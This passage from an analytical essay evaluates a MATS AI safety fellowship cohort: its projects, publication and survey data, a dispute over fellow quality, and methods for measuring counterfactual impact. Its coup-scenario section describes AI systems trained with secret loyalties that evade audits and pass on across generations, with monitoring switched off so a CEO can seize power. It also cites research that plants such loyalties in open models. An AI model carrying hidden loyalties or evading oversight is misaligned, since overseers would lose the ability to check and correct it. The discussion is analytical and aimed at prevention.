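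Petri is probably the most widely used of the five projects, but MATS can take only part of the credit. Anthropic's alignment team did the original work with the fellows, and Anthropic has credited both MATS and its own fellows programme. Isha Gupta, another fellow with McAleer, led work on a companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often and how severely a model shows one chosen behaviour.

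### Filtering training data token by token

Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it, by training the model to refuse or trying to make it forget (unlearning). People with access to the model can often reverse both. Rathi and his mentor, Alec Radford, tried to keep the model from learning the material. Rathi's August abstract called the approach "extremely effective, cheap, and robust" but gave no figures. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) provided them. Rathi lists affiliations with Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford is independent.

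Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous abilities because their models were too small to have any worth measuring. They wanted a model that was bad at medicine but still good at biology. Earlier researchers had removed whole documents from the training data, which also throws away useful text. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads.

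They first labelled a sample of text with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features people can interpret. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule helped catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then used these labels to train a small classifier that needed little compute, and ran it over the full training data. During training, they kept the model from learning to predict the medical tokens, and either left those tokens in the text or replaced them with a placeholder.

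The second version worked best. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it caused a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" in medicine, meaning that an ordinary model could predict medical text equally well with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold.

The 7,000-fold figure is probably less reliable than the 30-fold one. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and in this kind of training, computing power grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the largest model would have used about 900 times as much as the smallest. An ordinary model with one seven-thousandth of the largest model's computing power would be smaller than any of these, so the figure seems to be an extrapolation. Still, the gap between 7,000 and 30 is wide enough that token filtering very likely did much better.

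The filtered models also scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, while their performance in biology fell slightly at most. The researchers then retrained models on medical text, as an attacker might. A model trained with medical tokens removed from its data needed 13 times as much text to recover its medical ability as one that had gone through unlearning. But larger models recovered with a smaller share of their original training compute, so filtering delays but does not stop an attacker with full access to the model.

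After refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens removed refused medical questions about twice as often as unfiltered models, despite their lack of medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford think these questions are easy for a filtered model to recognise because it only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. But the filtered models were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

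It is still unclear whether the result carries over to dangerous subjects, which may be harder to filter than medicine, with its fairly recognisable vocabulary. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can work when harmful and useful abilities are closely linked, such as those for attacking and defending computer systems. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studies filtering in protein models, which are closer to the biological risks.

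*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, an extra training penalty meant to make a capability harder to restore. Its experiments give some evidence that token filtering becomes more useful as models grow. Suppression, however, resisted retraining better when applied to whole documents than to single tokens, possibly because the token labels were noisy.

### A coup scenario

Kastner, whose mentor was Eli Lifland, wrote a new branch of "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. In the scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. The AIs escape human control in one ending, and in the other the government partly nationalises AI and a small committee oversees it. In Kastner's branch, the head of the leading company takes power instead. The finished version is Kastner (2025), *How an AI company CEO could quietly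 take over the world*. The writer Scott Alexander helped with the text.

Kastner assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, that one company has a clear lead, and that its chief executive is willing to seize power. He admits that the first two assumptions are in some tension, because it is hard to be sure of instilling a goal that nobody can verify. He also notes that many safety researchers doubt the first.

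The story starts in July 2027, when the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has private use of an AI that refuses nothing and keeps no logs. In August, he claims to be investigating spies and persuades a few employees to give him extra access. He switches off some of the monitoring, and copies of his AI retrain the company's other systems to serve him in secret.

The government sets up an oversight committee soon afterwards, but by then the AI that advises it is loyal to him. Each generation of AI passes the loyalty on to the next. In 2028, the AI helps persuade the government to merge rival projects into his. It then spreads through the economy, the media and the armed forces, and an ally of his wins the presidency, so he never needs to stage an open coup.

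In his August abstract, Kastner called this his "best guess for how an AI-enabled coup would unfold", which does not imply that he thinks a coup is likely. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI at 2% to 20%, provided that AIs themselves do not take over. That range covers every route to such a dictatorship, so this particular one must be less likely. Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true. If a story has eight steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence has only a 17% chance (0.8⁸).

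A scenario is more useful for finding where someone could stop the events it describes. The early steps are the most useful for this because they depend on ordinary failures: one person with too many permissions, an unlogged model, and monitoring that a few employees can switch off. Kastner recommends early transparency rules, tamper-proof oversight of everyone at AI companies, and no exemptions for AIs used internally. The later steps are harder to learn from because by then the AI can get past almost any obstacle. Kastner also warns policymakers not to focus too much on this one scenario, since the culprit could be a head of state or a small group, and the AI's loyalty need not be secret.

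Researchers have since begun to study the central step experimentally. Kwon and colleagues, in the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, name company executives among the people such an AI might serve. They report that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and that tests of the model's outputs alone can miss them. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the paper proposes building more of these models for study and testing how well existing defences work on them. This makes the August 2027 step more plausible, but a simple loyalty in a small model is much less than that step requires, which is a loyalty that survives several generations of AI and every audit.

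## How the results can be judged

MATS has published fairly little about how this cohort turned out. It posted the list of projects eighteen days after the symposium, too early to cover later papers or jobs. MATS's page for the cohort gives only its size, dates and format. MATS does not appear to have written a full retrospective like those for summer 2023 and winter 2023-24. In the *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 8.9 out of 10 on average, and mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of fellows. Half the fellows said they might otherwise have done research on their own that summer.

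The latest study of alumni careers, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024), is also too old to help, because it covers only the first four programmes, up to summer 2023. Ryan Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an update, but it doesn't seem to have been published. The remaining sources are the May 2026 analysis, which MATS wrote to improve its admissions, and an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, when the cohort was still at work or had only just finished.

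### Publications

MATS tracks its alumni's papers and citations. According to MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, 10 of the 21 fellows who left after the research phase and 47 of the 75 who went on to the extension had at least one publication, for a total of 57 of 96 (59%). Two of the 98 fellows are missing, possibly because MATS assigns people who took part more than once to their latest cohort. The table combines the same two groups for each cohort, except winter 2026, which has no extension group yet.

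| Cohort | Fellows tracked | With a publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| Summer 2024 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| Summer 2025 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

The later cohorts look worse mainly because they had less time to publish. MATS estimates that fellows from summer 2024 had about two years and those from winter 2026 about six months. Eight and a half months had passed since the summer 2025 fellows' symposium, and some were probably still in the extension. Time doesn't explain all the differences, though, since the winter 2023-24 fellows had the longest and still published less often than the next two cohorts. A fair comparison would count what each cohort had published by the same point, such as nine months after its symposium. This can't be done with MATS's figures because they don't include publication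 dates.

The gap between 48% for fellows who left and 63% for those who stayed is weak evidence that the extension helped. Mentors' endorsements and reviews of research plans largely decided who could stay, so the group that stayed probably had more promising projects to begin with. The group that left is also very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gap runs from about −9 to +39 points, so there may be no real difference. A benefit is still plausible, because MATS reported in its retrospective on the spring 2024 extension that almost all the fellows felt they had only begun to build momentum in the first ten weeks and were far from publishable results.

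A count of publications may also miss work such as Petri, which is software, and Kastner's coup scenario, which is an essay. Citations give some idea of how much other researchers use a paper, and the fellows who stayed for the extension had a mean of 8.3 citations, against 0.9 for those who did not. But one heavily cited paper can raise a mean a lot, and the median fellow in the extension group had one publication.

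### The alumni survey

The survey's affiliation figures look much more favourable, but they cannot be placement rates. The percentages MATS published imply that, of the 33 respondents from this cohort, 32 reported an affiliation with an AI safety organisation and 31 with a frontier lab (a company developing the most advanced AI). The respondents had at most just finished the research phase, and many may have counted the fellowship itself or their mentor's employer as an affiliation.

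The figure for frontier labs is especially hard to believe. In comments on his November 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025), Kidd wrote that 22% of all alumni worked on AI safety at for-profit companies and about 2% more worked on AI capabilities at frontier labs. MATS says in its commentary on the survey that 50% to 80% or more of respondents worked at AI safety organisations, but no cohort in its table is below 83%. Perhaps MATS miscoded the answers. Even if it coded them correctly, the results may be skewed, because people chose whether to respond and MATS warns that those who did were probably more engaged and successful than the rest.

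The other answers are more believable. Twelve of the 33 reported a publication and seven reported funding after MATS, which is about what one would expect so early. Across all cohorts, the benefits respondents named most often were better research or technical skills (32 people), a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). These counts contradict MATS's commentary, which says that respondents named skills less often than connections and credentials.

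MATS has also advertised that 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. Those figures cover people who graduated before 2025, so they don't measure this cohort's outcomes.

### The dispute over quality

The sharpest public criticism came in the discussion of Kidd's post on the LessWrong forum. Kidd had argued that the field should train more people and found more organisations, and mentioned that MATS's bar had risen with every programme for four years. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, replied that the median participant had obviously become worse over the last few cohorts. He said that half of the participants could not really explain, at the end of the programme, why AI might threaten humanity's survival or long-term future. He allowed that they might be better machine learning researchers.

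Kidd pointed to falling acceptance rates and said that mentor ratings, job placements and CodeSignal scores had consistently risen. Based on his own experience, he thought the claim about existential risk was wrong. He thought Habryka was noticing a move from theoretical to experimental research, which Kidd welcomed.

Habryka rightly rejected the acceptance rate as evidence. As a programme becomes more prestigious, it attracts more applicants who want the prestige, which would also lower the acceptance rate. These applicants have more reason to learn what the selectors measure. Habryka also suspected that mentor ratings were rising because more mentors wanted only machine learning skill. Kidd said this was basically correct and that most of the technical mentors Habryka rated highly also cared mainly about research ability and thought fellows could learn strategy on the job.

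Habryka and Kidd agree on much of what changed but disagree about what the field needs. Habryka thinks large organisations want people to carry out existing plans, and that a programme which serves them will produce too few people able to judge whether those plans are good. Kidd thinks most of the mentors his advisors rate highly need strong experimenters, though he expects strategic knowledge to become more valuable as AI does more of the experimental work. He also said MATS had repeatedly tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but that fellows had shown little interest in them compared with its seminars.

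The most direct evidence about this cohort came from a fellow who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025. The fellow met some people in 2025 who seemed never to have thought much about existential risk, but said most were very concerned about it. In a poll the fellow ran, a significant minority seemed to have pre-ordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the subject. The fellow guessed that quality had gone down slightly, with fewer very impressive people than in 2023 but also fewer very incompetent ones. One person's impressions are weak evidence, but they only partly fit Habryka's claim, and "half" looks like an exaggeration.

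Another commenter, who also mentors for MATS, criticised the research itself. After walking around the latest poster showcase, held on 22 August 2025, the commenter said a large majority of the projects seemed "shallow". The commenter's example of deeper work was by Tom Ringstrom, whose poster in MATS's list proposes a way for AI agents to plan using decision rules other than maximising expected value. The commenter blamed incentives, because even if a mentor wants a fellow to spend the summer thinking, a project with visible results is better for the fellow's career. To counter this, the commenter had chosen fellows for the next cohort who would be happy to think for the whole programme without producing much.

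The programme's design supports the point about incentives, since fellows have to write a research plan, present a poster and apply for the extension within ten weeks. Kidd replied to a similar comment that pressure from the extension might not be large, because MATS had accepted 75% of fellows into it. Someone asked what share had applied. MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of extension applicants, which would imply that nearly everyone in this cohort applied and about one in five applicants were rejected. Competition is milder than for most research jobs, but a fellow without results could still reasonably worry about being rejected.

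"Shallow" is harder to assess. The commenter admitted to only skimming the posters, and was looking for attempts to understand how intelligence works. By that standard, a tool like Petri is shallow however many people use it. The same disagreement about what matters underlies another commenter's charge that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors working on the real technical problems of alignment. Kidd said this referred to two mentors, and that MATS had relied on its advisors and on feedback from past fellows. The critic later called MATS the most impressively well-run organisation they had encountered, but still held that deferring to a committee did not excuse choosing the wrong research.

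### Mentor evaluations across cohorts

Mentor evaluations offer a partial test of both sides' claims. MATS has published the distribution for four cohorts.

| Cohort | Evaluations | Mean | Middle half | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 6.38 to 8.12 | 22% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 76 | 7.34 | 6.50 to 8.00 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 6.56 to 7.75 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 6.75 to 8.25 | 40% |

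(The 22% for summer 2024 must be too low, because a quarter of the ratings in that cohort were around 8.12 or higher.)

When Kidd and Habryka argued in November 2025, only the first three of these cohorts had finished. The mean had risen slightly and then fallen slightly, which matches neither the steady rise Kidd described nor the steady fall Habryka described, though Kidd may have been thinking of earlier cohorts as well. The winter 2026 mean is clearly higher, but different mentors gave the ratings, and they may have marked more generously.

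The middle half of the ratings spanned the narrowest range in summer 2025. This fits the returning fellow's impression of fewer standouts and fewer very weak people, although the ratings do not go back to summer 2023. If a few exceptional people account for most of a cohort's influence, a narrower spread could reduce that influence even if the average stays the same.

None of this is good evidence about fellows' strategic understanding. Mentors rate AI safety knowledge, but their four ratings mostly follow their overall opinion of the fellow, and a mentor who wants a good experimenter will think highly of one. Habryka asked whether MATS could break the ratings down by mentor. Comparing returning mentors' ratings across cohorts would at least remove the effect of new mentors. The returning fellow suggested that admissions include a short closed-book test on the main arguments about AI risk.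 Giving the test at the end of the programme as well would address his complaint more directly.

### What would have happened without MATS

Even excellent results would not show how much MATS contributed to them, because fellows might have written similar papers or found similar jobs anyway. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, argued in 2026 that no talent programme in the field had properly tried to determine what difference it made. She checked 17 programmes, including MATS, and found that none had published a comparison group, whether of rejected applicants, matched outsiders or people chosen at random. Those that discussed the difference they made had simply asked their participants about it.

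Thomas-Walters considered MATS among the more open of the 17, but its evidence has the same weakness. In the *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, 78% of respondents thought it possible or probable that they owed their publication to the programme. That figure combines a weak answer (possible) with a fairly strong one (probable), and only 46% of the alumni responded. She was more struck by another figure in the 2024 analysis: 30% of alumni would have taken part for no stipend at all. People that keen might well have entered the field without MATS. The May 2026 analysis suggests something similar about this cohort, since reviewers' scores for an applicant's earlier publication record were the strongest single predictor of publishing after MATS.

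She argued that a job placement adds to the field only if the person would not otherwise have got such a job and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Researchers could study the second condition by asking hiring managers who else was in the final round and what they would have done without the person they hired.

For the first condition, she proposed comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. The method is called regression discontinuity. If s is an applicant's score, c is the cut-off and Y is the outcome, the estimated effect is:

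E[Y | s just above c] − E[Y | s just below c]

Here E means the average. Applicants on either side of the cut-off should be about equally able, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the programme. She suggested full-time work on AI safety eighteen months after the admission decision as the main outcome. A researcher can often find this out from public profiles without a survey.

For summer 2025, those eighteen months ended around November 2026, so MATS could now make such a comparison. It would be harder than it looks from the formula, because each stream ranked its own applicants. With no single score or cut-off, MATS would have to find the near misses stream by stream. Some near misses also found another way in, as five of Nanda's applicants did. Others may have gone to similar fellowships, and for them the comparison would show the benefit of MATS over the next best programme.

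Small samples are another problem. Suppose that 80% of 30 fellows just above the line later worked in AI safety, compared with 60% of 30 people just below it. The margin of error on that 20-point gap would be about 23 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Thomas-Walters therefore recommended pooling data from several programmes.

The result would also apply only to people near the admission cutoff. One organiser of another programme objected that most of the benefit comes from the top few participants, who never come close to rejection. Thomas-Walters replied that those people are the most likely to succeed without help. That reply is reasonable for jobs, but less so for new organisations. One alumnus in the 2024 analysis wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, and Kidd attributes the remark to Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive. If the alumnus is right, one such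 outcome could outweigh many ordinary placements, and a comparison of near misses would almost certainly not capture it.

Another commenter in the same debate wanted stronger evidence and proposed a randomised trial. MATS would pick more good applicants than it had room for, choose among them by lottery, and follow both those admitted and those turned away for several years. The lottery would remove the doubt about whether the two groups were alike from the start.

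Kidd's main objection was about time. He thinks advanced AI may be only a few years away, so even one cohort of slightly weaker fellows could be a significant loss. He also thinks MATS's most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. He added that mentors are volunteers and MATS's main clients, and that MATS cannot make them work with people they did not choose. He described the goal as getting talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually.

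These are decent reasons not to run a lottery, but they hardly apply to a study of past applicants. Thomas-Walters pointed out that such a study would not change any admissions or take up mentors' time. If the goal is speed, researchers can also measure that by comparing how long fellows and near misses took to find their first job in the field. MATS would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data, and should publicly commit to which outcomes it will measure and how before anyone looks at the results.

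Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed investigations of MATS's impact but had not published any of them. He doubted that an outside evaluator without serious expertise in AI safety strategy would do better, though he said he would prefer an independent study by a capable team. Outsiders cannot check whether the unpublished investigations used a comparison group. The work may well be good, since the funder had every reason to look carefully before giving MATS millions of dollars.

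A training programme can also do harm. A commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* recalled helping to recruit people for AI safety through workshops between 2018 and 2020. The commenter's most obvious success was a participant who arrived uninterested in the subject, decided to work on it, and a few months later took a job making OpenAI's models more capable. Kidd estimates that only about 2% of MATS alumni do such work at frontier labs. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not address the objections that safety jobs at these companies also do harm, or that companies this rich could pay to train their own staff.
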